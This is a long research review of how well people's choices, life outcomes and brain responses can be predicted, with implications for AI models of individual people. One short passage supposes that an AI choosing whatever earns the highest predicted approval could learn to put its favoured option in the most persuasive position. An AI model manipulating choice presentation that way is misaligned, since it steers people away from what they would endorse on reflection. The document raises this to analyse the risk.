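The stronger an unnoticed influence is, the more accuracy a model loses by omitting it, but the most famous estimates of such influences have not held up well. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined parole decisions in Israel. It covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days, according to a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Jerome Frank Vindicated*. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The paper reported that favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The judges did not all hear the same number of cases per session, so the figures for the end of a session are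 based on few cases. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* notes that on most days the rate did not quite reach zero.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed lawyers, a judge and officials for *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), and learned that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they won parole about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. This ordering would make the success rate fall during a session even if the judges never tired, but it would not by itself lower the rate from 65% to nearly zero.

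Another possibility, raised by the psychologist Andreas Glöckner (2016), is that a judge who wants to stop for lunch on time may avoid starting a case that looks long. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five, so the last cases before a break would tend to be quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations produced a decline in favourable rulings in this way, without any hunger or fatigue. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued that the reported effect, roughly two standard deviations, was too large to be believable, because everyone would already have noticed it in daily life.

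Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), who include two of the original researchers, collected new data from the same setting for *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* and found a "similar, though weaker" pattern. The pattern remained when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and 11 other recorded characteristics did not differ with position in the session. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little support for his explanation. On this evidence, a prisoner's place in the queue probably affects the ruling, but by less than the famous figures imply. Nobody has established whether the cause is hunger, mood or the strain of repeated decisions, so a designer would not know which of these to measure.

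### Priming and nudges

Behavioural priming is the idea that incidental cues change what people do without their knowledge. In a well-known experiment by John Bargh and colleagues (1996), students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age. *Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment with 120 people, timed them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no effect. In a second experiment, participants who saw the words walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to, which suggests that the experimenters' behaviour cued the participants.

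A larger test had a similar outcome. A 1998 study reported that people who had thought about professors did 13% better on a trivia quiz than people who had thought about football hooligans. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018) combined replications from 23 laboratories with 4,493 participants and found a difference of 0.14%. These failures undermine the claim that passing cues have large effects on complex behaviour, but they do not rule out every kind of priming. For example, seeing one word helps people recognise a related one.

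Nudges are deliberate changes to how a choice is presented, such as making one option the default. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43, where d is the difference between two groups' average results, measured in standard deviations. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. Suppose a nudge does nothing, and many teams test it on two groups of 50 people. By chance, a few will find a statistically significant difference, which at this sample size means a d of at least about 0.4. If only those teams publish, the average effect in the literature will be above 0.4.

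Mertens and colleagues saw signs of this bias in their data. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same studies with methods that estimate how many results are missing, and the average effect fell to d = 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. They also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average is close to zero. The evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

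DellaVigna and Linos (2022) largely avoided publication bias by obtaining the complete records of two American organisations that test nudges for governments. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, nudges raised the rate of the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The organisations' trials were also much larger and often tested milder changes, so publication bias may not explain the whole difference.

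### Influence from other people

The influence of other people can be just as hard to notice. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Participants consistently denied that the others had affected them. People who only heard the researchers describe the experiments also predicted that bystanders would make no difference. A language model trained on what people say about themselves could make the same mistake, although its training data may also include descriptions of the bystander effect.

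Small influences on individuals can also add up to large differences between groups. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) demonstrated this with a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

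The researchers measured each song's success by its share of all downloads in its world. They measured its unpredictability by the average difference between its shares in two worlds:

uᵢ = average over all pairs of worlds j and k of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ|

Here mᵢⱼ is the share of song i in world j. A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 10% in another differs by 8 points between them. If listeners' tastes alone determined success, the shares would differ only by chance, because the visitors to each world were drawn at random from the same pool. The differences were larger when visitors could see the counts, and larger still when the website listed the songs in order of popularity. Popular songs also gained a larger lead over the rest. The songs that did best among visitors who saw no counts rarely did badly in the other worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but the others could end up almost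 anywhere. One song that ranked 26th out of 48 among visitors who saw no counts came first in one world and 40th in another.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data and found that the download counts influenced which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A person model could therefore predict correctly whether someone would like each song and still fail to predict what that person would download, if it lacked data on which songs others had made popular. Even perfect knowledge of all 14,341 visitors' tastes would not have been enough to predict the winner in a particular world without the counts as they developed.

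The same dependence on others can make people easier to predict. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) estimated how much information a Twitter user's earlier posts, and those of their contacts, contained about the user's next words. From this they calculated an upper limit on the accuracy of any prediction method. The posts of eight or nine contacts allowed about as much accuracy as the user's own. With enough contacts, the limit reached 95% of what it was when the user's own posts were included too.

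The 95% is a share of the achievable accuracy, not the share of someone's words that friends' posts predict. It also doesn't measure influence. Friends tend to be alike and react to the same news and football matches, so their posts may be similar even if none of them affects the others. This matters when an AI plans to change something. If a woman cycles to work because her friends do, persuading the friends to take the bus may change her behaviour, but it won't if they all cycle because they live near the same cycle path. Predicting the next word of a post is also very different from predicting what its author would choose or approve.

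### When a model can leave the setting out

The size of an influence determines how much a model can gain by including it. Suppose half of a population meets an influence that raises their answers by d standard deviations, and the other half does not. The influence then accounts for this share of the variance in answers:

share = d² / (d² + 4)

| Influence | d | Share of variance | Chance that a random influenced person gives a higher answer than a random uninfluenced one |
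|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges, corrected for publication bias | 0.04 | 0.04% | 51% |
| A small effect, for comparison | 0.2 | 1% | 56% |
| Nudges, as first estimated | 0.43 | 4.4% | 62% |
| Parole judges, as first reported | about 2 | 50% | 92% |

If most unnoticed influences are as weak as the corrected average for nudges, leaving any one of them out of a model would barely reduce its accuracy. Together they could still matter, since about 40 independent influences with a d of 0.2 would be enough to produce all the noise in people's repeated answers in Twin-2K-500. Removing that noise would require measuring all 40 at the moment of the decision.

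When a strong influence changes from one moment to the next, information about a person's character is not enough to model it. A model can't work out from a judge's character how many cases she has heard since lunch. An AI would need live data about the setting, such as the order of the cases, the options on the screen, or the download counts that a visitor can see. Some of this is easy to record, but some, like an argument at breakfast, would require close surveillance.

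The AI may also control the setting. If it decides which option comes last in a row or which one is the default, it has that information without observing anyone. However, an AI that picks whatever gets the highest predicted approval could then learn to put its favoured option in the most persuasive position. Its predictions of people's answers could be accurate and still be a poor guide to what they would endorse on reflection. Comparing predictions for several arrangements would help to detect this, as it would with preference reversals.

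### Average effects and individual differences

All these estimates are averages. If putting an option last raises everyone's rating by five points, the AI can make the same correction for everybody. It models individuals more accurately only if the model captures how the effect differs between them, for example ten points for one person and zero for another.

Learning this takes far more data. If an experiment divides its answers equally between two conditions, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of 2σ/√n, where σ is the typical spread of the answers and n is their number. On the Twin-2K-500 questions, people's answers had a spread of about 26 points out of 100, so an experiment that asks each person once would need 676 people to estimate an average effect with a standard error of two points. When one person is questioned repeatedly, the answers vary less, with a spread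 of about 16 points, but estimating that person's own effect as precisely would still take 256 answers. Long before then, the person would probably be bored, suspicious or repeating earlier answers from memory.

Comparing groups of people requires less data, but still a lot. Suppose older people are more sensitive to an influence than younger people, and the difference is half as large as the average effect. If researchers split their sample evenly by age, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average effect, so they need 16 times as many people to detect the difference as clearly. For a weak influence, the differences between people may be too small to be worth finding. An AI would most need to know who is susceptible to strong influences.

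### Whether language models reproduce these effects

A language model might have learned about such influences from its training text, which would save a designer from measuring them. But it may then repeat published findings instead of predicting what people do. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of published main effects, where changing one factor changes people's behaviour, but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions are closer to what a model of a person needs to predict, since differences in how people react to the same situation are also interactions. Language models also often produced larger effects than people did, and produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

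Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4o reproduced eight of nine classic findings about business operations, with effects similar in size and direction to those found in people. It also cites work in which models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretically best decisions than to the ones people actually made. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that different models can give substantially different answers, so a result from one may not hold for another. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that most of the studies it reviews aimed to reproduce general behaviour, not that of individuals.

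Reproducing a published effect is weak evidence that a model can predict people if the paper may have been in its training data, as the Columbia twins' mixed results with preselected options suggested. Failed replications offer a good test. If a model predicts that words about old age make people walk slowly, it is probably repeating the early literature rather than predicting people correctly. The early findings are still cited. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, cites the 1996 work of Bargh and colleagues as a foundation for testing whether images prime AI models. Such tests measure how the models themselves react, not whether they can predict people's reactions.

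Wu's experiments on choice blindness show how much language models can differ from people. Besides the 50 people, Wu tested 15 language models as judges of AI replies. After each choice, the experimenter thanked the model for preferring the reply it had rejected and asked it to explain why. Nine models accepted the false choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Unlike the people, the models still had their earlier answer and reasons in front of them, in the prompt. When Wu had them first give a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every false choice. Explicit pressure to change their minds was far more effective, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4% across 13 models. Wu did not ask the models to imitate people, but their behaviour gives no reason to expect that they would miss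 a false choice when a person would, or for the same reasons.

When a model exaggerates an influence, including it can make predictions less accurate than leaving it out. Park's most detailed twins overstated experimental effects by a factor of 4.9. If an influence moves people's answers by one point, a model with that bias predicts 4.9 points and is off by 3.9, while a model that leaves the influence out is off by one. Leaving an influence out gives the smaller error whenever the model would more than double it. Designers therefore need experiments with real people to find out how much to shrink a language model's estimates of such effects before using them.

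## Genes, bodily states and brain scans as inputs

People cannot report influences they do not notice, but some of these may be measurable in the body. Biological data also do not depend on honesty or self-knowledge. A DNA sample measures something fixed for life, a sleep tracker follows a person's condition from day to day, and a brain scanner records activity while the person thinks. The value of such data to a person model depends on how much they improve predictions about one individual, compared with information that is cheaper to collect.

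### Polygenic scores

Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny statistical association with a trait such as years of education. A polygenic score adds these associations up for one person:

Sᵢ = Σⱼ βⱼ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that person i carries (0, 1 or 2), and βⱼ is the strength of that variant's association with the trait, which researchers estimate from a large sample of other people. An early score, described in *Genetic link between family socioeconomic status and children's educational achievement*, explained about 3% of the variance in British pupils' exam results and 1% of the variance in their intelligence. Two more recent scores in *Assessing the contribution of genetic nurture to refractive error* each explained about 8% of the variance in years of education. Using either of these two scores reduces the typical error by only 4% compared with predicting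 the average for everyone.

The two scores came from separate samples and were equally accurate, yet they correlated at only 0.51 in the same people. If one score puts someone at the 90th percentile, the best guess for the other is about the 74th. A designer would get noticeably different descriptions of an individual from the two scores.

Scores are even less accurate at predicting differences between siblings. *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* correlated the difference in scores with the difference in traits across thousands of pairs of people. The last two columns convert these correlations into the chance of correctly guessing which of two people has the higher trait value, assuming both differences follow a bell curve.

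| Trait | Correlation, unrelated pairs | Correlation, siblings | Correct guesses, unrelated pairs | Correct guesses, siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.345 | 0.271 | 61% | 59% |
| Body fat percentage | 0.319 | 0.245 | 60% | 58% |
| Years of education | 0.256 | 0.089 | 58% | 53% |

Polygenic scores explain 6.6% of the variance in education between unrelated people but only 0.8% between siblings. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* also found that prediction was weaker within families, by about half for IQ and school grades but only 12% for height and 15% for body mass index.

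Siblings grow up with the same parents, and the genetic differences between them arise randomly at conception. Between unrelated people, a genetic score for education also reflects family circumstances. In *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits*, a score calculated from children's genes explained 3.0% of the variance in their cognitive ability and the same share of the variance in their families' socioeconomic position. The children's genes did not cause that position, but parents pass on both genes and circumstances, so each can be used to predict the other. Having siblings may also affect the results, since *Evaluating indirect genetic effects of siblings using singletons* found that a score's association with education was 12% stronger in people who had siblings than in those who did not.

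A model can legitimately use this family information to make predictions, but asking what someone's parents did for a living is cheaper than sequencing DNA and may well be more accurate.

### Why an inherited trait can be hard to predict

Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait, within one population, that comes from genetic differences:

h² = Var(G) / Var(Y)

G is the total effect of a person's genes on the trait, and Y is the trait itself. Researchers can estimate heritability by comparing how similar identical and fraternal twins are, without identifying any of the variants involved. Twin studies typically put the heritability of years of education at around 40%, about five times what the scores above explain. To predict an individual's education from DNA, researchers also have to know which variants matter and by how much, and their estimates of these tiny effects contain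 a lot of error.

The correlation of 0.51 between the two education scores gives a rough measure of how much this error matters. If the scores share a signal but have independent errors, 0.51 is the share of each score's variance that is signal, as with repeated answers. The scores explained 7.7% and 8.0% of the variance in education, so a score with no estimation error would explain about 7.85% / 0.51, or roughly 15%. Larger studies could therefore almost double the variance that such scores explain, but most of the gap to 40% would remain. Rare variants that the scores leave out may explain part of that gap, and twin studies may also overestimate heritability.

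A genetic score for a trait with 40% heritability could explain at most 40% of the trait's variance, a correlation of 0.63, even if it captured the effect of every variant. Genes cannot explain why a person answers differently this month than last. A genetic score also describes a broad trait, whereas most of the stable signal in people's answers to Twin-2K-500 came from their reactions to particular questions.

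### Sleep loss

Bodily states can change from one day to the next, so measuring them might explain some of the noise in repeated answers and raise the test-retest ceiling. Researchers can create some of these states in a laboratory, such as sleep loss, so they know what they changed. In contrast, nobody has established whether hunger affected the parole judges. Lim and Dinges (2010) combined results from 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. The average effect on lapses of attention was large, at 0.78 standard deviations. The effect on the accuracy of reasoning was 0.13 and could have been due to chance.

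How much a model gains from sleep data also depends on how many people are sleep-deprived. If a share p of the population is affected, and the effect is d standard deviations, it accounts for this share of the variance:

share = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

An effect of 0.78 accounts for 13% of the variance in lapses if half of the population is deprived of sleep, but 1.2% if only one person in 50 has been up all night. Sleep data would therefore add little to the average prediction, but they could prevent large errors about the few people affected.

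People also differ in how badly sleep loss affects them. Van Dongen and colleagues (2004) kept 21 adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions. Some were consistently impaired much more than others, and stable differences between individuals explained about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the variance, depending on the measure. A model could therefore estimate a person's sensitivity from their performance after a few bad nights. Asking how tired they feel would be a poor substitute, because the people who felt worst were not necessarily those who performed worst.

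These experiments mostly measured performance rather than preferences. They give good reason to expect that an exhausted person will miss a warning light, but they provide much less evidence about whether the same person will vote differently or reject an offer they would have accepted after a night's sleep.

### Linking brain scans to differences between people

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. For many years, researchers scanned about two dozen people per study and looked for correlations between the scans and people's abilities or symptoms. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, tested this approach on three collections of scans from about 50,000 people in total.

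Most of the analysis used scans of 3,928 children aged nine or ten to correlate brain measures with 41 psychological and demographic measures. Ignoring sign, the median correlation was 0.01. Only the strongest 1% exceeded 0.06, and the strongest that replicated in a separate group was 0.16.

The standard error of a weak correlation is about 1/√n, where n is the number of people. With 25 people it is 0.2, so chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual threshold for significance, a study needs about

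n ≈ (2.8 / r)²

people. For r = 0.06 that is about 2,200. A study that tests many brain regions has to use a stricter threshold, which raises the number to 9,500. Marek and colleagues found that with fewer than 500 people, only about 5% of significant results replicated.

Predictions are more accurate when they combine many brain measures. The best such model predicted children's crystallised intelligence, which covers learned knowledge such as vocabulary, with a correlation of 0.39. It would correctly rank two children about 63% of the time. But a vocabulary test is a better way to measure a child's vocabulary than a brain scan, which costs about $1,000 an hour. Cognitive tests can also be very reliable. On the battery that Marek and colleagues used for overall cognitive ability, repeated scores correlate at 0.90.

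Other researchers objected to the claim that such studies always need thousands of people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argued that models combining many brain measures can replicate with fewer. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, pointed to improvements in study design. Smaller samples would make research cheaper, but a replicable finding can still be too weak to predict much about an individual. A correlation of 0.39 leaves 85% of the variance unexplained, however many people the researchers scanned.

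### Scanning the same person again

Scans of brain activity are also inconsistent. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* reports that Elliott and colleagues (2020) combined 90 studies that scanned people twice during the same task and found an average reliability of 0.397. That reliability caps any predictor's correlation with a single scan at about 0.63.

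Behaviour can be measured much more reliably than the brain activity that accompanies it. In *The YOUth cohort study*, people did a task that required holding back responses. Their behaviour had a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.44 and 0.52 for two measures of their brain activity.

Better tasks may improve reliability, but the evidence is mixed. In the same study, reliability reached 0.64 for one measure in an emotion task, and comparing faces with houses gave more reliable results than comparing faces with rest. However, *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* notes that across Elliott's 90 studies, neither the type of task, its length nor the time between scans significantly affected reliability.

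More reliable scans would still not predict behaviour well. Raising reliability from 0.40 to 0.64 would increase a correlation of 0.16 with some behaviour to only about 0.20. Measurements of the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, already have a reliability above 0.96, yet Marek and colleagues found that thickness was only weakly related to ability and mental health. The main problem is that the brain differences scanners can measure have little relation to the behavioural differences researchers want to predict.

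Marek and colleagues exempted within-person studies from their requirement for thousands of participants. These studies track changes in the same brain, for example before and after a treatment, so stable differences between people cannot obscure the effect. Repeated scans can also produce a precise map of one person's brain. This is more useful for modelling a person, since an AI could learn how activity in Maria's brain relates to her choices. At $1,000 an hour, though, scanning a million people for ten hours each would cost $10 billion.

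### Models that predict brain responses

A newer kind of model predicts the scan itself. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) combined existing AI models of text, sound and video to predict how people's brains respond to films, and won an international competition. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, TRIBE v2, which draws on over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people.

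TRIBE v2 predicts the average brain better than individual ones. In the data with the clearest signal, its predictions for people it had not been trained on had a correlation of close to 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice as high as for the median person's own scan. This is possible because a single scan contains a lot of noise, as well as features peculiar to that person. Like the success of the item mean against digital twins, this result does not show how accurately individuals can be modelled.

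The researchers then trained the model further on up to an hour of scans from each new person, which significantly improved its predictions for that person. Some of the gain may reflect individual differences, but some may come from adjusting to a new scanner or set of films. Testing one person's adjusted model on another person from the same data set would help separate the two. *RABBiT* (2026), a model of brain responses to speech that can also adapt to new listeners, again used a group average when evaluating TRIBE v2.

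Neither version of TRIBE predicts what anyone will do. d'Ascoli and colleagues say that their model treats the brain as a passive observer. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) tested whether its output might predict behaviour anyway. For each second of a video, the study reduced the predicted activity P at V points on the cortex to a single number:

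eₜ = √[(1/V) Σᵥ Pₜᵥ²]

This measure of response strength did not predict which parts of a video people replayed most, as it should have if strong brain responses meant that viewers were gripped. The measure is crude, since it gives fear, boredom and interest the same score if they produce equally strong activity. A better measure might predict more, but finding one would require comparing brain activity with behaviour, an area where brain research has struggled.

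### Copying a whole brain

Whole-brain emulation would reproduce the process that generates behaviour, so it would not need to search for correlations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both give the same outputs as the original, but an emulation also gives them for the same internal reasons. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

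To build an emulation, researchers would need a map of the brain's wiring down to the synapses, the connections between neurons. They would also need recordings of neural activity and data on the molecules that determine each synapse's strength. They may have to include hormones, non-neuronal cells and the rules by which connections change as a person learns. Nobody knows which of these details are essential.

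| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | Complete, in about ten individuals | About half of its neurons |
| Fruit fly | Complete in adults of both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, roughly 1% |
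| Human | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

In the human sample, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells. Recent zebrafish projects cost around $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in one human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, though costs have been falling quickly. Storing the images would take at least 2 billion terabytes. Mapping the wiring also requires removing the brain and cutting it into very thin slices, which is a bigger obstacle for a system that consults living people.

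Researchers have used wiring diagrams of fruit flies' neurons to simulate the flies' movement. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a virtual fly whose modelled neurons control 96 leg muscles. When the researchers prompted it to turn, some of its neurons showed activity similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons while it walked made it turn. The company Eon Systems claimed a complete emulation of a fly's brain in a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. But the company based its brain model on published work and had not released the part that connected the brain to the body.

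Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The wiring diagram gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. The published model behind Eon's work gave every neuron the same properties and scaled all connections by one constant. This can work in flies because their brains are very alike and their wiring determines much of what they do, but learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Because the method relies on individuals hardly differing, its success in flies is poor evidence that researchers could capture what makes one human different from another.

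### When a model might have experiences

A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be someone who can suffer. Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Nonperson Predicates* argued that an AI searching for the most accurate model of a human may arrive at one detailed enough to be a person, though not necessarily the same person. His *Mindcrime* returned to the example of Fred. To find out whether Fred is unhappy, an AI might run thousands of versions of him, some of them miserable, and delete each one that did not fit the evidence. Nick Bostrom calls such harm inside a computation "mind crime". It could happen even if the AI treated everyone outside the computer perfectly.

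Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a "nonperson predicate", a test that returns either "not a person" or "don't know". It must never return "not a person" for a person, even if it returns "don't know" for any number of harmless programs. The AI would run only models that the test classifies as "not a person". A test that rejects everything except an empty program would be safe but useless, so a good one has to pass models that predict people well. Yudkowsky had no such test. Philosophers disagree about which programs could be conscious, and an AI barred from the obvious ways of modelling people may find an unusual one that the test wrongly passes.

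A reader asked why the AI could not work out the answer itself. The reply was that it would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Another reader suggested letting the AI reason about detailed models in the abstract but not run them, much as Christiano's AI would reason about a person's conclusions without simulating the person. Yudkowsky also suggests designing AI systems that do not model human minds in great detail.

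One objection is that predicting behaviour does not require reproducing a mind. An average of survey answers, for example, predicts people without having experiences. Yudkowsky anticipated a version of this objection, that a model's abstractions and probabilities keep it from being conscious, and replied that nobody knows this to be true. His reply has some force for a detailed model of someone's thoughts, but very little for a regression with a few hundred coefficients. The question is harder to settle for large language models playing a person. *The Interests of Digital Minds* compares people who dismiss such doubts to pest exterminators who hear possible knocking inside a sealed building and release the gas because they are not sure.

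Keeping models coarse probably sacrifices little accuracy in everyday predictions, since there is no evidence that a more mind-like simulation would have fixed the weaknesses of the Columbia twins. The conflict is sharper for proposals that depend on what someone would endorse after years of reflection. Few of the person's past answers are relevant to that, so designers have the strongest reason to reproduce the person's actual thinking. A model that did so for years of simulated time would also be the most likely to have a life that someone could harm.

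## Long-term studies of lives, drift and updating

The tests of digital twins compared predictions with answers that people gave within weeks or months. An AI might consult its model of a person for years, while that person changes jobs, falls ill, has children and changes their mind. The model may fail to predict these changes, and it may still describe the person as they were before them. Prediction contests have measured how well anyone can predict events in a person's life. Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, show how quickly a description of someone goes out of date.

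### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Researchers interviewed parents, teachers and the children, gave the children psychological tests and visited their homes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest held in 2017, before outsiders had access to the data from age 15. Teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine, and the age-15 outcomes for half the families. For the other half, they had to predict the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered eviction or material hardship, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training.

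The organisers scored each set of predictions by

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1.

The best scores among the 160 teams were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is 11% smaller than when predicting the average for everyone, and a score of 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller. The organisers also built a simple benchmark from four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. It did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many teams.

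The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most dissimilar sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, so combining them improved accuracy little. Every method failed on much the same families, mainly those whose children had unusually high or low grades and those that had experienced something uncommon, such as an eviction.

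These scores do not directly measure how predictable minds are, because an eviction depends partly on a landlord and a layoff partly on an employer. But such events change what people need and want, so an AI that cannot foresee them will also struggle to foresee what someone will want in six years.

### Why the predictions missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families and interviewed 73 people. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below what the winning model had predicted. The main interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

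They divide prediction error into two parts:

expected squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

X is the recorded information, Y is the outcome and f(X) is the prediction. The term E[Var(Y | X)] measures how much outcomes differ among people with identical records. Lundberg and colleagues call it "irreducible error" because no algorithm can remove it without more information. The remaining term, "learning error", measures how far the predictions are from the average outcome of people with the same records.

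The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. Bella had a happy, stable childhood, but her father died after the researchers had collected the last of the predictors. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. In the term the survey happened to cover, he worked in the basement and played video games. His grade average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school and her grandparents took her in, none of which was in the data. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

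Collecting more information about each person would reduce irreducible error, but it can increase learning error. A model with a coefficient for each of 1,000 variables and each pair of them has 500,500 coefficients to estimate, and the teams had 2,121 children with known grades to learn from.

The interviews cannot show how much each event mattered. Other children lose a father or work in a basement and keep their grades, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments showed that people readily give plausible causes for what they did. But Charles's case shows why no description of a nine-year-old, however detailed, could have been enough. An AI in regular contact with his family might have learned about the basement in time. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions to be better over very short periods and for outcomes that closely follow their own earlier values. Many everyday uses of a person model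 are of these kinds, such as predicting this week's preferences from last week's.

### Whole-population records and a simple question

The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had rich data on only a few thousand families, whereas Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, had records of about six million people in Denmark. Their model, life2vec, represents a life as a text in which each job, payment, move or diagnosis is a short sentence with a date. They trained it on records for 2008 to 2015, then used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the following four years.

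Life2vec scored 0.41 on a corrected version of the Matthews coefficient, a correlation between yes-or-no predictions and outcomes. This was 11% better than the strongest alternatives. It also predicted people's answers to four questions about extraversion better than random guessing. Savcisens and colleagues concluded that accurate individual predictions are possible with detailed enough data. A correlation of 0.41 is well above the roughly 0.22 implied by the Fragile Families scores for yes-or-no outcomes such as eviction, but slightly below the 0.45 implied by the best scores for hardship and grades. Life2vec's predictions still missed many deaths, and diagnoses may be much more informative about death than records are about other parts of life.

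A Dutch contest tested an adapted version of life2vec on births. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers, with about four million people to learn from. Others used a long-running survey, with 987. The score combines precision, the share of predicted parents who did have a child, with recall, the share of actual parents whom the model identified:

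F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Basis of the prediction | F1, registers | F1, survey |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| People's stated intention to have a child | not recorded | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned life2vec | 0.57 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.57 | not tested |
| Best model (decision trees) | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

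When the best survey model predicted that someone would have a child, it was right 91% of the time, but it missed a third of the people who had one. The best register model missed slightly more, and nearly half of the people it predicted would have a child did not. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. But the register model still made larger errors when Sivak and colleagues applied both models to the same people.

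The survey's advantage came largely from asking people what they intended. This variable alone gave a score of 0.64, and only 38% of the survey models scored higher. The two survey models that the researchers retrained without it did much worse. Decades of official records about a person's income, housing and relatives could not replace the person's own answer. That supports asking people directly when an AI needs to know their plans, although 12 of the 337 partnered women in the survey who expected no further child had one within three years.

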